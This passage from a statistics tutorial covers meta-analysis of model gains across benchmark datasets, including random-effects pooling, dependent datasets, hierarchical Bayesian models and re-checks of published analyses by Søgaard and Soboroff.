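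| E | 0.016 | −0.008 to 0.041 |

Without E, the estimate falls by more than a third, and in the fixed-effect model it falls by more than half, from 0.035 to 0.015. Without D, the gain looks clearly positive, but the Hartung–Knapp interval of 0.0005 to 0.069 barely excludes zero, and only because $q$ is 0.77, which reduces the standard error. The conservative version that Röver and colleagues examined gives −0.004 to 0.073, which includes zero.

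A leave-one-out table shows how much the conclusion depends on each dataset, but it doesn't justify removing one. D is the only dataset with a loss, and dropping it for that reason would bias the average upward. A good reason to drop it would be a fault an analyst could have found without seeing the gain, such as wrong labels or overlap with the training data. Even then, Deeks and colleagues recommend reporting the results with and without the outlier.

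### What does the average estimate?

A random-effects average is easy to interpret if the datasets are a random sample from a population of tasks. The datasets in benchmark suites such as BEIR are not a random sample, because the suites' builders pick them deliberately. Statisticians disagree about what the average means in such cases, and about whether to use the random-effects model at all.

*Statistical Models for Meta-Analysis* describes one position, in which the analyst treats the datasets on the list as the only ones of interest and doesn't generalize beyond them. This approach is often called the fixed-effects model, with "effects" in the plural because the true gain can differ from dataset to dataset. Rice and colleagues show that the precision-weighted average and its standard error remain valid even when the true gains differ. The average then estimates a weighted average of the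 true gains on these datasets.

In the running example, the weights are proportional to the number of queries, so 0.035 estimates the average gain on a query drawn from all five collections combined. Rice and colleagues consider this kind of average useful when the combined population resembles one that people care about, and less useful when very unequal sizes make it unlike any real population. Stevens objects, in *The applicability to systematic reviews of common effect, random effects, and fixed effects approaches*, that the quantity being estimated depends on the variances of whichever studies a review happens to find. The same objection applies to benchmarks, since the analysis would estimate a different quantity if the builders of E had collected 500 queries instead of 1,000.

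An analyst can avoid that objection by choosing the weights in advance. With equal weights, the average gain on the five datasets is 0.026, with a standard error of $\sqrt{\sum V_i}/5 = 0.0078$ and a 95% interval from 0.011 to 0.041. The random-effects estimate is also 0.026, but its Hartung–Knapp interval runs from −0.011 to 0.063. Both intervals can be correct. The treatment is almost certainly better on average over these five datasets, but the evidence that it would be better on average over others like them is weak.

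The opposing position is that people rarely care only about the datasets on the list. Researchers test on BEIR to learn how a model will do elsewhere, and an analysis limited to the list provides no basis for predicting that. Higgins and colleagues argue that the random-effects model requires exchangeability rather than random sampling of studies, and they call the belief that it needs random sampling a common misinterpretation. Exchangeability is the judgment that the true effects may differ but that nobody can say in advance which will be larger. A person who makes this judgment can reason as if the true gains came from one distribution, even though nobody drew them from one.

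Rice and colleagues reply that exchangeability alone gives no direct reason to estimate the mean of that distribution, apart from convenience in calculation. Julian Higgins co-wrote both papers. *What am I missing* (2017), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, criticizes the fixed-list approach. It argues that people try to treat varying effects as fixed because they are reluctant to state prior beliefs about how much effects vary. With five datasets, such beliefs would matter a great deal, since the data are consistent with any $T$ from 0.010 to 0.090. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, the analyst states these beliefs explicitly.

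For benchmarks, the disagreement depends mostly on whether the datasets are exchangeable, which analysts can examine before they see the results. If an expert can predict where the gain will be largest from descriptions of the datasets and the two models, the datasets are not exchangeable. For example, a retriever trained on questions about Wikipedia will probably gain more on Natural Questions than on a collection of arguments. The analyst can then add the relevant property as a moderator and treat only the remaining differences as exchangeable. Predicting the gain on a new dataset also requires that it be exchangeable with the old ones, so five English collections can't support a prediction for legal search in Finnish, however well the statistical model fits them.

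The fixed-list average with weights chosen in advance is therefore the right result for a claim about a benchmark, such as "the new model is better on BEIR". For a claim about new datasets, the analyst should use the random-effects model, describe the kind of dataset meant, and report the prediction interval along with the average. Both results can appear in the same table. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) likewise estimates benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy separately.

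## Dependent datasets and multilevel models

The pooling formulas so far assume that each dataset provides independent evidence. This is often false for benchmark suites, because their builders reuse documents, questions and even whole tests. If two datasets share most of their content, the gain on one largely repeats the gain on the other, and ordinary pooling counts the same evidence twice.

### How datasets come to depend on each other

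| What the results share | Example |
|---|---|
| Documents | In BEIR, FEVER and Climate-FEVER search nearly the same 5.4 million Wikipedia articles |
| Queries | The passage and document tasks of TREC's 2019 Deep Learning Track have the same test queries |
| Translated items | The ten language versions of MGSM's mathematics questions |
| A subset of the items | BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks from the larger BIG-Bench |
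| Items scored by several metrics | nDCG@10 and recall for the same queries |
| The baseline | Three new retrievers, each compared with the same BM25 run |

Shared content can make gains correlated across datasets in two ways. First, the sampling errors can be correlated, because questions that happen to favor the treatment in the English version of a test probably favor it in the German version too. Second, related datasets tend to have similar true gains. A retriever that suits Wikipedia will probably do well on every Wikipedia collection, even with different queries. Correlated true gains affect the uncertainty of a claim about new datasets, but not that of the average over a fixed list, where the only uncertainty comes from sampling error.

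A shared baseline creates strong dependence between gains. Suppose three models' item scores all have standard deviation $s$, and each pair of models has correlation $r$. The gains of two of the models over the third then have a covariance proportional to $s^2(1-r)$ and variances proportional to $2s^2(1-r)$, so their correlation is 0.5 whatever $r$ is.

Results on different datasets can be dependent even when the datasets share nothing. If an experimenter trains each model only once, a lucky seed can raise the treatment's scores across the whole suite.

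### What the correlation costs

Suppose $m$ gains all have variance $V$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum consists of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho V$ each. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{mV + m(m-1)\rho V}{m^2} = \frac{V}{m}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

Standard pooling omits the bracketed factor, which accounts for correlation between datasets. With ten datasets and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, so the true variance is 5.5 times the naive one and the naive standard error is too small by a factor of 2.3. The ten datasets carry as much information as $10/5.5 = 1.8$ independent ones. Adding more datasets with the same correlation hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent datasets can never exceed $1/\rho = 2$.

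The error is even larger if the analyst estimates $V$ from the spread of the gains. Correlated gains lie closer together than independent ones, so the estimate is only about $(1-\rho)V$. In this example, that makes the estimated variance of the mean 11 times too small. A low $I^2$ in a suite of near-copies is therefore no evidence that the gain would carry over to other data. Counting wins has a similar problem, as did Fisher's method in the simulation with dependent datasets.

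The same formula applies to repeated experiments on one dataset. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, use it for cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly split a dataset into training and test parts. The training parts overlap, so the results are correlated. With ten-fold splits, the usual approximation for the correlation is 0.1, and 100 results are worth about nine independent ones. (The paper's appendix prints the fraction upside down, which would make the variance grow with the number of results.)

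### Remedies, from the simplest to the most demanding

The simplest remedy is to merge related datasets before pooling. When the datasets are translations of the same questions, the analyst averages each question's scores over the languages and computes the paired standard error from these per-question averages. BEIR likewise averages the 12 CQADupStack forums into one result, and Soboroff merged some TREC collections. Merging takes little effort, but it hides any differences among the merged datasets.

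Merging related datasets can also change the estimate. Suppose datasets C and D in the running example are two forums from one website. Merging them gives one dataset with 500 queries and a gain of 0.004. The random-effects average over the four remaining datasets rises from 0.026 to 0.033 because the two weakest results now count as one dataset. Its Hartung–Knapp interval runs from −0.006 to 0.072. Analysts should therefore decide on the families before they see the gains.

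Keeping one dataset per family is about as easy, provided that the dataset is chosen by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the one with the largest test set or the most complete judgments. The amount of information lost depends on the correlation within the family. At a correlation of 0.9, ten datasets carry only as much information as 1.1 independent ones, so discarding nine loses almost nothing. At 0.5, discarding nine loses nearly half of the information. Analysts can similarly choose one primary metric when there are several, and analyze each treatment separately rather than pool the gains of several treatments over a shared baseline.

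A three-level meta-analysis keeps every dataset and models the families explicitly. The gain on dataset $i$ in family $j$ is

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + g_j + h_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gain, $g_j$ is the family's deviation from that average, $h_{ij}$ is the dataset's deviation from its family's average, and $e_{ij}$ is the sampling error. The ordinary random-effects model has no $g_j$.

For example, suppose the variances of the three terms are 0.0004, 0.0002 and 0.0002. Any two gains in a family then have a correlation of $0.0004/0.0008 = 0.5$. A single dataset from no family estimates the average gain with a variance of 0.0008, while the mean of a ten-member family has a variance of $0.0004 + 0.0004/10 = 0.00044$. The family therefore gets 1.8 times the weight of the single dataset, whereas ordinary pooling would give it ten times the weight.

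The model needs a reasonable number of families, some with several members, to separate the spread between families from the spread within them. Its simplest form also assumes that sampling errors are independent, which is wrong when datasets are translations or subsets of one another. A team with item scores can calculate the covariances. If two datasets share the same $n$ items, the covariance of their gains is the covariance of the item differences divided by $n$. Analysts without item scores have to guess the correlation and check whether the conclusion holds under other guesses.

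Robust variance estimation avoids most of that guessing. It starts with any reasonable weights $w_i$ and adds up the weighted deviations within each family before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{robust}} = \frac{1}{\sum w_i}\sqrt{\sum_j \Big(\sum_{i \in j} w_i (Y_i - M)\Big)^2}$$

This is Miller's clustered standard error with families of datasets in place of reading passages. With equal weights in the running example, treating C and D as one family raises the standard error from 0.0128 to 0.0150, because both gains are below average and their deviations add up. A simple correction for having only four families raises it to 0.0173. The formula doesn't require a model of the dependence within a family, but it does require many independent families, and four are far too few for a reliable interval.

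### A mixed model for the item scores

A team that holds the item scores can skip the separate calculation for each dataset and fit one model to all the scores. A mixed model combines fixed terms, such as the average gain, with random terms that vary from group to group. Let $x$ be 1 for the treatment and 0 for the baseline. The score on item $i$ of dataset $d$ in family $f$ is then

$$y = \mu + a_d + c_i + x\,(\beta + g_f + h_d + k_i) + \varepsilon$$

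| Term | What it absorbs |
|---|---|
| $a_d$ | Difficulty of the dataset for both models |
| $c_i$ | Difficulty of the item for both models |
| $g_f$ | The family's departure from the average gain |
| $h_d$ | The dataset's departure from its family's gain |
| $k_i$ | The tendency of an item to favor one model wherever it appears |
| $\varepsilon$ | Remaining noise, such as random variation in a model's answers |

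The average gain is $\beta$. The software assumes that each random term has a mean of zero and estimates its variance. The term $c_i$ pairs the two runs on each item; without it, the model would treat them as independent samples. The term $k_i$ represents chance variation shared by translations of the same item. The software can separate $k_i$ from $\varepsilon$ only if an item appears in several datasets or the models answer it more than once. For right-or-wrong scores, the right side of the equation gives the log-odds of a correct answer, and $\beta$ is a log odds ratio that the analyst should convert back into points.

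Omitting a random term can change what the result means. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two ways of combining human and AI judgments, using a mixed model with cases nested in datasets. Its formula, `accuracy ~ 0 + strategy + (1 | dataset / case)`, includes the equivalents of $a_d$ and $c_i$ but no term that lets one strategy's advantage vary between datasets. Like the fixed-effect model, it therefore assumes that the advantage is the same in every dataset, here on the log-odds scale. Replacing the dataset term with `(strategy | dataset)` would let the advantage vary.

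Mixed models also have practical drawbacks. Standard software assumes the same residual variance on every dataset unless the analyst specifies otherwise, and it often fails to estimate all the variances when there are few families.

### Shrinkage in a Bayesian hierarchical model

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of an unknown quantity was before the experiment. It combines the prior with the data to give a posterior distribution. The model of Corani and colleagues, which Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2017), in *Time for a Change*, recommend to machine learning researchers, applies this to the differences between two classifiers on many datasets. The cross-validation results on dataset $i$ vary around a true difference $\delta_i$, and the true differences come from a common distribution:

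$$\delta_i \sim t(\delta_0, \sigma_0, \nu)$$

This is a random-effects model that uses a Student distribution instead of a normal one. The Student distribution's heavier tails, controlled by $\nu$, allow for a few datasets with unusual gains. The model accounts for correlation between results on the same dataset but treats different datasets as independent. If a suite contains families of related datasets, an analyst needs to add a family level to the model.

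Estimating all the gains together pulls each one toward the average. This is shrinkage, and in a simplified version with normal distributions the estimate is

$$\hat{\delta}_i = w_i Y_i + (1 - w_i)M, \qquad w_i = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + V_i}$$

Using $T^2$ for $\sigma_0^2$ in the running example gives:

| Dataset | Observed gain | Weight on its own gain | Shrunken gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.060 | 44% | 0.041 |
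| B | 0.030 | 76% | 0.029 |
| C | 0.010 | 86% | 0.012 |
| D | −0.020 | 61% | −0.002 |
| E | 0.050 | 94% | 0.049 |

After shrinkage, A falls behind E, and the loss on D almost disappears. Corani and colleagues prove that shrinkage multiplies the expected squared error by $w_i$ if the average and the spread are known. In simulations where the true differences clustered around two values, contrary to the model's assumed distribution, the error still fell from 0.00036 to 0.00017 with five datasets and 0.00012 with 50. This improvement is an average over datasets, however, and if the treatment really does harm on D, shrinkage makes that harder to see.

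### Practical equivalence

A significance test tests the hypothesis that the gain is exactly zero, which is almost never true of two different models. Benavoli and colleagues instead define a region of practical equivalence, or "rope", a range of differences too small to matter. Their default for classification accuracy is one percentage point in either direction, and other metrics may need a different range. They then compute the probabilities that the first model is better by more than this margin, that the second is, and that the two are practically equivalent.

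Their results on 54 datasets show why this is useful. J48 is a decision-tree learner, and J48gr is a version that adds branches to the finished tree. J48gr wins on most datasets, so the Wilcoxon test finds a clear difference, with a p-value that rounds to zero. But nearly all the differences are below one point, and the hierarchical model gives a probability of 1.00 that the two are practically equivalent. For AODE and hidden naive Bayes, two refinements of the naive Bayes classifier, the Wilcoxon p-value is 0.65, which could mean that they are similar or that the data are too noisy to tell. The hierarchical model again gives a probability of 1.00 for practical equivalence.

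Corani and colleagues simulated two classifiers with a typical difference of half a point. With 50 datasets, the Wilcoxon test found a difference about a quarter of the time. The hierarchical model never found one, and it classified the two as equivalent about 40% of the time. However, it was less likely than the Wilcoxon test to detect true differences just outside the range it treats as equivalent, though the two methods performed similarly for differences above two points.

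The three probabilities are easy to misinterpret. To calculate them, the software draws thousands of plausible values for the average, spread and shape of the distribution. For each draw, it finds the most likely outcome on a new dataset, and it reports how often each outcome comes first. A result of 0.90 for "better" therefore means 90% confidence that "better" is the most likely outcome, which is a much weaker claim than a 90% chance of being better on the next dataset. In the running example, a normal version of the model with a flat prior on the spread and a margin of 0.01 gives about 90% for the first quantity and 68% for the second, which is usually the one needed to choose a model for a new task.

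Researchers can also test for equivalence without Bayesian methods, using two one-sided tests. If one test rejects an average gain of at least +0.01 and the other rejects an average gain of at most −0.01, the results support the conclusion that the two models are equivalent on average. Corani and colleagues rightly point out that merely failing to reject differences of +0.01 and −0.01 doesn't show equivalence.

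### Do the priors decide the result?

When there are few datasets, the prior on the spread of the true gains can strongly influence the results. These are results for the running example under two priors, again with a normal distribution of true gains and a margin of 0.01. Under the flat prior, every spread is equally plausible. The half-normal prior, with a scale of 0.01, gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation of the true gains is below 0.02.

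| Prior on the spread | Average gain is positive | Next dataset: better | Next dataset: equivalent | Next dataset: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 91% | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.01 | 99% | 84% | 13% | 3% |

Both rows use the same data, but the estimated risk of a noticeable loss on the next dataset is six times as high in the first row. An analyst who wanted a favorable result could get one by choosing the second prior.

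Even with 54 datasets, the choice of prior can still affect the conclusion. When Corani and colleagues changed the prior on $\nu$, the probability favoring hidden naive Bayes over J48 rose from 0.87 to 0.95, the level at which they declare a difference. The other results changed by at most a few points. Reducing the upper limit of the flat prior on the spread by a factor of ten made no difference, but both limits were so high that this was a weak test.

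Defenders of Bayesian methods reply that the prior is stated openly, so other researchers can criticize it. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *HiBayES* and add that earlier evaluations often provide a reasonable basis for a prior. They also recommend simulating data from the prior to check that it implies plausible results. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), a guide to statistical methods for NLP, advises researchers to state their hierarchical model and priors and usually to justify them. The conventional random-effects interval makes a stronger assumption than a prior does, because it treats the estimated spread of 0.025 as exactly right.

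The reply is convincing when the analyst has real information about the spread. Tateno's stored runs, for instance, would show how much one retrieval model's gain over another usually varies across tasks. Without such information, the analyst should report results under several priors together, and with five datasets these may disagree. Some current work avoids the issue. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) keeps to a frequentist framework, although it acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favor of Bayesian methods.

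### Hierarchical models for language-model evaluations

HiBayES is a software package and set of methods from the UK AI Security Institute for analyzing language model evaluations. In one demonstration, Luettgau and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks, with between 257 and 3,498 questions each. Their statistical model nests benchmarks within domains and domains within each language model, and estimates all the accuracies together on the log-odds scale. GPT-4o was more accurate on DS-1000, a data-science coding test (95% interval 47–53%, against 34–40% for Claude), and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (80–83% against 75–78%). Ordinary t-tests also showed these two differences.

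The two language models answered the same questions, but this hierarchical model has no term for individual questions. It therefore doesn't account for the pairing, which probably makes the comparison less precise. Adding the term $c_i$ from the mixed model above would fix this.

The package's rule for equivalence is a more serious problem. Luettgau and colleagues call two models equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one, so poor data make equivalence easier to establish. A model that answers 5 of 10 questions correctly has an interval of roughly 24% to 76%, so it would be "equivalent" to a model measured precisely at 35% or at 65%. A region of practical equivalence for the difference avoids this problem, because a noisy comparison leaves most of the probability outside the region.

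Some of the priors are also stronger than "mildly informative", which is how the paper describes them. In an analysis of Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, the prior on the spread between domains is half-normal with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. This puts 95% probability on a standard deviation below 0.2, or about five percentage points near 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 47% in one domain and 84% in the other, a difference of 1.8 in log-odds. The prior didn't distort these two estimates much, because they rest on thousands of questions. But two domains are too few to correct the prior on the spread between domains, so a prediction for a third domain would probably be too confident.

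A follow-up study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares four ways of calculating uncertainty. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of a bootstrap that resamples clusters. This stability is useful when each run is expensive, but a strong prior also makes estimates stable, whether or not they are accurate.

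Other recent models account for dependence within a benchmark. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, separate an agent's ability from the difficulty of each task, and allow repeated runs to vary more than independent coin tosses would. Allowing this extra variation improved the fit on both benchmarks they studied, the mathematics test AIME 2025 and the agent benchmark Toolathlon. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, cluster test prompts by the similarity of their vector representations. Clustering could help when nobody has recorded which items are related, and it might also help identify families of datasets.

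The 2026 study DEPART applies a hierarchical model to a whole suite. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, tested seven language models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. They analyzed nine benchmarks of knowledge and understanding separately from six of reasoning. The random terms are crossed, not nested, because the same language appears in many benchmarks and every model answers in many languages. Benchmarks have fixed effects, while models, languages and the interactions between models, benchmarks and languages have random ones. (The paper's main equation omits the interaction between benchmark and model, but its text and results include it.)

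| Source of variation | Understanding: share of variance | Standard deviation | Reasoning: share of variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 0.149 | 12.7% | 0.057 |
| Benchmark × model | 13.6% | 0.061 | 46.3% | 0.119 |
| Model × language | 6.9% | 0.044 | 9.4% | 0.053 |
| Benchmark × language | 3.6% | 0.031 | 4.3% | 0.036 |

The remaining variance comes mostly from noise and from differences in how models respond to the way their tokenizers split words. Languages differed by about 8 to 9 points before the analysis accounted for their properties. Script, language family, distance from English and available resources explained 79% of the variance between languages in understanding and 92% in reasoning.

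The interaction between benchmark and model matters most for pooling gains because, unlike a benchmark's difficulty, it doesn't cancel out of a gain. It appears once for each model, so the gain between two typical models varies with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2} \times 0.119 = 0.17$ across reasoning benchmarks and 0.09 across understanding benchmarks. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that a single average for multilingual reasoning is misleading and that researchers should report each benchmark separately.

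The contrast between the two groups may be partly due to dependent datasets. Five of the nine understanding benchmarks are versions of MMLU, so a language model that does well on one should do well on the others, but the analysis has no term for that family. The consistency across understanding benchmarks may therefore say little about tests unrelated to MMLU. The shares also depend on the choice of language models, which range from 3.5 billion to 122 billion parameters. Seven models of similar size would probably differ less, which would reduce the 66.7%. The analysis also uses average scores rather than individual answers, so it can't separate uncertainty due to small test sets from other noise. Adding a term for the MMLU family and fitting the analysis to individual answers would address the first and last of these problems.

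## Three published analyses, checked step by step

Søgaard, Soboroff, and Sertkan and colleagues each applied meta-analysis to real models. Readers can recompute many of the results from the published numbers alone, and doing so reveals at least one fault in each analysis that changes what the results mean.

### Predicting gains on new datasets

Søgaard asked whether a meta-analytic average predicts a model's gain on new datasets better than a plain average does. A researcher can test this by setting some datasets aside, computing both averages from the others, and checking which is closer to the gain on the datasets set aside.

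The first experiment used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from 20 online discussion groups. The treatment was naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently. The baseline was a perceptron, which adjusts its word weights whenever it misclassifies a training example. Søgaard built 288 classification problems in which the training and test posts came from different groups. In one, the classifier learns to separate posts about IBM computers from posts about baseball, and is then tested on posts about Macintosh computers and motorcycles.

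The effect size was error reduction, the share of the perceptron's errors that naive Bayes removes. Søgaard estimated its variance from 50 paired bootstrap samples. He then drew *k* problems at random, averaged their error reductions in several ways, and compared each average with the mean error reduction on five new problems. He repeated this 20 times for each *k*.

The second experiment did the same with pairs of parsers from CoNLL-X, a 2006 competition in parsing many languages, for which each system had 12 sets of results. These are the average errors of the predictions:

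| Experiment | *k* | Plain average | Fixed-effect | Random-effects | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | 5 | −0.1656 | −0.0350 | −0.0428 | −0.0400 |
| Newsgroups | 10 | −0.1402 | −0.0329 | −0.0413 | −0.0359 |
| Newsgroups | 15 | −0.0809 | −0.0799 | −0.0804 | −0.0704 |
| Parsing | 5 | 0.0531 | 0.0525 | 0.0526 | 0.0489 |
| Parsing | 7 | 0.0928 | 0.0852 | 0.0852 | 0.0858 |
| Parsing | 9 | 0.0587 | 0.0574 | 0.0574 | 0.0532 |

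Søgaard concluded that meta-analysis predicts better than a plain average. With five or ten Newsgroups problems, the fixed-effect estimate's error is less than a quarter of the plain average's. With 15 problems, the advantage almost disappears, although the p-value is still below 0.001. In parsing, the differences are small and are significant only for *k* = 7.

The test sets were of similar size, so the weights probably differ because of the effect size itself. Suppose naive Bayes makes ten more errors than the perceptron. If the perceptron made 200 errors, the error reduction is −5%, but if it made 20, the reduction is −50% and very uncertain. Meta-analysis gives the second result little weight, while a plain average gives both results equal weight.

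#### An interval in the wrong place

Søgaard also reports intervals for 25 of the Newsgroups problems. The fixed-effect mean is 4.6%, with an interval from 3.9% to 5.2%. The plain mean is 3.9%. The random-effects interval runs from −6.5% to 6.6%, so its midpoint is almost zero.

The printed interval, centred on zero, can hardly be right. Its width, with 25 datasets, implies that the true error reductions have a standard deviation of about 17 points. With that much spread, the random-effects weights are nearly equal, so the estimate should be close to the plain mean of 3.9%, and an interval of the printed width would run from about −3% to 10%. Søgaard also describes the random-effects mean as only slightly different from the fixed-effect mean, which does not fit a midpoint of zero. The most likely explanation is a misprint or a calculation error. The corrected interval would still include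 zero, so the correction would not affect his observation that random-effects intervals are much more cautious.

#### Errors that cancel

A more serious problem is that the table averages signed errors. A method that predicts 20 points too much in one repetition and 20 too little in the next has an average error of zero, even though both predictions are far off. The table therefore measures bias but not the size of individual errors.

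The plain average should be unbiased in this design. Both it and the result it has to predict are means of randomly chosen datasets, so the difference between them should average zero over many repetitions. Chance is a poor explanation for the −0.1656 in the first row, because with a spread of 17 points between datasets, the average of 20 errors should usually be within 0.05 of zero. Either the spread was much larger than the printed interval implies, or the procedure differed from its description. For example, if all 20 repetitions used the same five held-out problems, each row would amount to little more than one comparison.

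The p-values may have a similar fault. Søgaard used Wilcoxon tests to compare each method's errors with those of the plain average, but does not state whether the errors were absolute or signed. If they were signed, the tests don't show which method predicts better. Both methods predict the same held-out result, so it cancels when one error is subtracted from the other, leaving only the difference between the two estimates. The tests would then show only that the fixed-effect estimate is consistently higher than the plain average, which would explain how a difference of 0.001 at *k* = 15 could be so significant.

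The datasets also overlap. Two Newsgroups problems can have different training posts but the same test posts, so a held-out problem may partly repeat an observed one. The parsing analysis used nine observed and five held-out datasets, 14 in total, but only 12 were available, so at least two must have been in both groups.

#### The Gumbel variant

Søgaard found that as few as ten error reductions were enough to reject a normal distribution. He could not reject a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve often used for the largest of many values, and built a new estimate on it. The method fits a Gumbel distribution with location $\alpha$ and scale $\beta$ to the products of weight and effect size, $W_iY_i$, and divides its mean by the average weight:

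$$\hat{Y} = \frac{\alpha + 0.577\,\beta}{\frac{1}{k}\sum W_i}$$

This method resembles the fixed-effect model, whose estimate is the ordinary mean of the same products divided by the same average weight. The two estimates differ only because the mean of a fitted curve can differ from the mean of the data. They would be identical if the analyst fitted the curve by matching its mean and variance to those of the data.

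The justification also has a gap, because the tests were run on the error reductions, while the method assumes that the weighted products follow a Gumbel distribution. Two of the printed formulas are also wrong. The density lacks a minus sign, so it grows without limit, and the variance given for the combined effect is that of a single product. The Gumbel estimate has the smallest error in three of the six rows of results and the fixed-effect estimate in the other three (tied with random effects in one), so the results give no reason to prefer the Gumbel estimate.

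Søgaard's design is still the most useful of the three because it tests how well a pooling method predicts gains on new data, which is what users want from it. A convincing repetition would report the mean absolute error, use thousands of random splits, and hold out whole newsgroups. Until someone does this, the experiment is weak evidence that meta-analysis predicts new gains better than a plain average.

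### Stemming and feedback on ten TREC collections

Soboroff tested two standard search techniques, stemming and pseudo-relevance feedback, on ten TREC collections. Stemming reduces words to a common root, so a query for "running" also matches "runs". Pseudo-relevance feedback treats the top results of a first search as relevant, adds words from them to the query, and searches again. The metric was average precision. For each relevant document, it takes the share of relevant results among those ranked at or above that document, then averages these shares.

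Each technique had a summary effect of 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.04. At face value, ten collections were not enough to show that either technique helps on average.

However, the intervals are flawed because they ignore the pairing of the two runs by query. For each collection, the published code passes two means and two standard deviations to the meta-analysis, as if the runs had used different queries. On TREC-8, for example, the stemming plot shows a gain of 0.04 with an interval from −0.05 to 0.12, which implies a standard error of 0.043. If this were a paired standard error, the differences between the stemmed and unstemmed runs across the 50 queries would have a standard deviation of 0.31. Without pairing, it corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.22 in each run's average-precision scores, which is far more plausible.

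Soboroff also compared meta-analysis with score standardization, Webber and colleagues' method of rescaling each query's scores using a set of reference systems. On TREC-8, a paired test on the standardized scores is clearly significant. The meta-analysis did not use pairing, which may explain why the results differ. A paired test on the raw scores would also find the gain of 0.04 significant if the correlation between the runs were about 0.8 or more, which is quite possible for two versions of the same search engine.

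#### Which results the missing pairing affects

The gains are correct, since pairing changes only their variances. If the correlation is 0.8, every variance is five times too large, and each collection's interval is 2.2 times too wide. Cochran's $Q$ is then five times too small, so the analysis understates how much the true gains differ between collections.

The effect on the summary interval is less obvious. Suppose all $k$ collections have the same sampling variance $V$, and the observed gains have variance $S^2$. The estimated between-dataset variance is what remains after subtracting the sampling variance, $T^2 = S^2 - V$, so the variance of the summary effect is

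$$\frac{V + T^2}{k} = \frac{V + (S^2 - V)}{k} = \frac{S^2}{k}$$

An error in $V$ cancels out, because overstating it reduces $T^2$ by the same amount. But $T^2$ can't be negative, so once the overstated $V$ exceeds $S^2$, $T^2$ stays at zero and the summary interval becomes too wide.

This is probably what happened. With $T^2 = 0$, ten collections as precise as TREC-8 would give a standard error of $0.043/\sqrt{10} = 0.014$, close to the value of about 0.013 implied by the printed summary intervals. The inflated sampling variances therefore seem to account for almost all of the width of those intervals. The correct intervals are probably narrower, by a factor of up to 2.2 if the correlation is 0.8, and either technique's average gain might be significant.

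An analyst could check this from the ten printed gains alone. With equal weights, the Hartung–Knapp interval depends only on how much the gains vary, so the missing pairing doesn't affect it.

### How much power pooling adds

Soboroff also calculated the power of the two analyses. Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when the true average gain has some stated size $\mu$. With the normal interval, it is approximately

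$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{SE(M)} - 1.96\right), \qquad SE(M) = \sqrt{\frac{V + T^2}{k}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the second formula again assumes equally precise datasets. Power reaches 80% when the true average gain is 2.8 standard errors.

More queries reduce $V$, but only more datasets reduce the contribution of $T^2$. For the running example, suppose that the true average gain is 0.026 and the true spread between datasets is 0.025:

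| Design | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The five datasets as they are | 0.0131 | 50% |
| The same five with unlimited queries | 0.0111 | 63% |
| Ten datasets of the same kind and size | 0.0093 | 79% |

So doubling the number of datasets increases power more than adding unlimited queries to the original five. The Hartung–Knapp interval, which is more reliable with few datasets, reduces the power in the first row to about a third.

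A pooled analysis can have less power than the individual studies in it. Jackson and Turner (2017), in *Power analysis for random-effects meta-analysis*, point out that pooling always increases power under a fixed-effect model, but may not when the model includes variation between studies. They calculated the power of 1,991 medical meta-analyses and found that random-effects pooling needed about five or more studies to give more power than the individual studies fairly consistently.

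Soboroff reports power of 16.5% for stemming and 18.9% for feedback, and estimates that 80% power would take 60 or more collections. By the formula above, the two reported values correspond to average gains of 0.98 and 1.07 standard errors. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of collections, so reaching the 2.8 standard errors needed for 80% power would take about 82 collections for stemming and 68 for feedback.

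These figures were also calculated without the pairing. If the correlation between runs is 0.8 and the true gains don't vary between collections, the power is about 59% and 67%, and roughly 15 collections are enough. If the true gains do vary, the correct figures are between these and the published ones. The recommendation of 60 or more collections is therefore probably too high, and it isn't a good basis for planning an experiment.

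The figures also appear to be circular, because 0.98 and 1.07 standard errors are about the size of the gains that Soboroff observed. Power calculated for the observed gain adds no information to the p-value, since both depend on the same ratio of gain to standard error. Here the p-values would be about 0.33 and 0.28. The smallest gain the experiment could reliably detect is more informative. With ten collections and a standard error of 0.013, the average gain must be at least 0.036 for 80% power. Researchers can compare that with the smallest gain that would matter to a user.

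Power is lower still when collections share documents or queries. *Conducting power analysis for meta-analysis with dependent effect sizes* (Vembye, Pustejovsky and Pigott, 2024) provides methods and an R package, POMADE, for such cases. POMADE can estimate how many studies a planned meta-analysis needs and plot power under a range of assumptions about the dependence.

### DistilBERT against BERT on seven GLUE tasks

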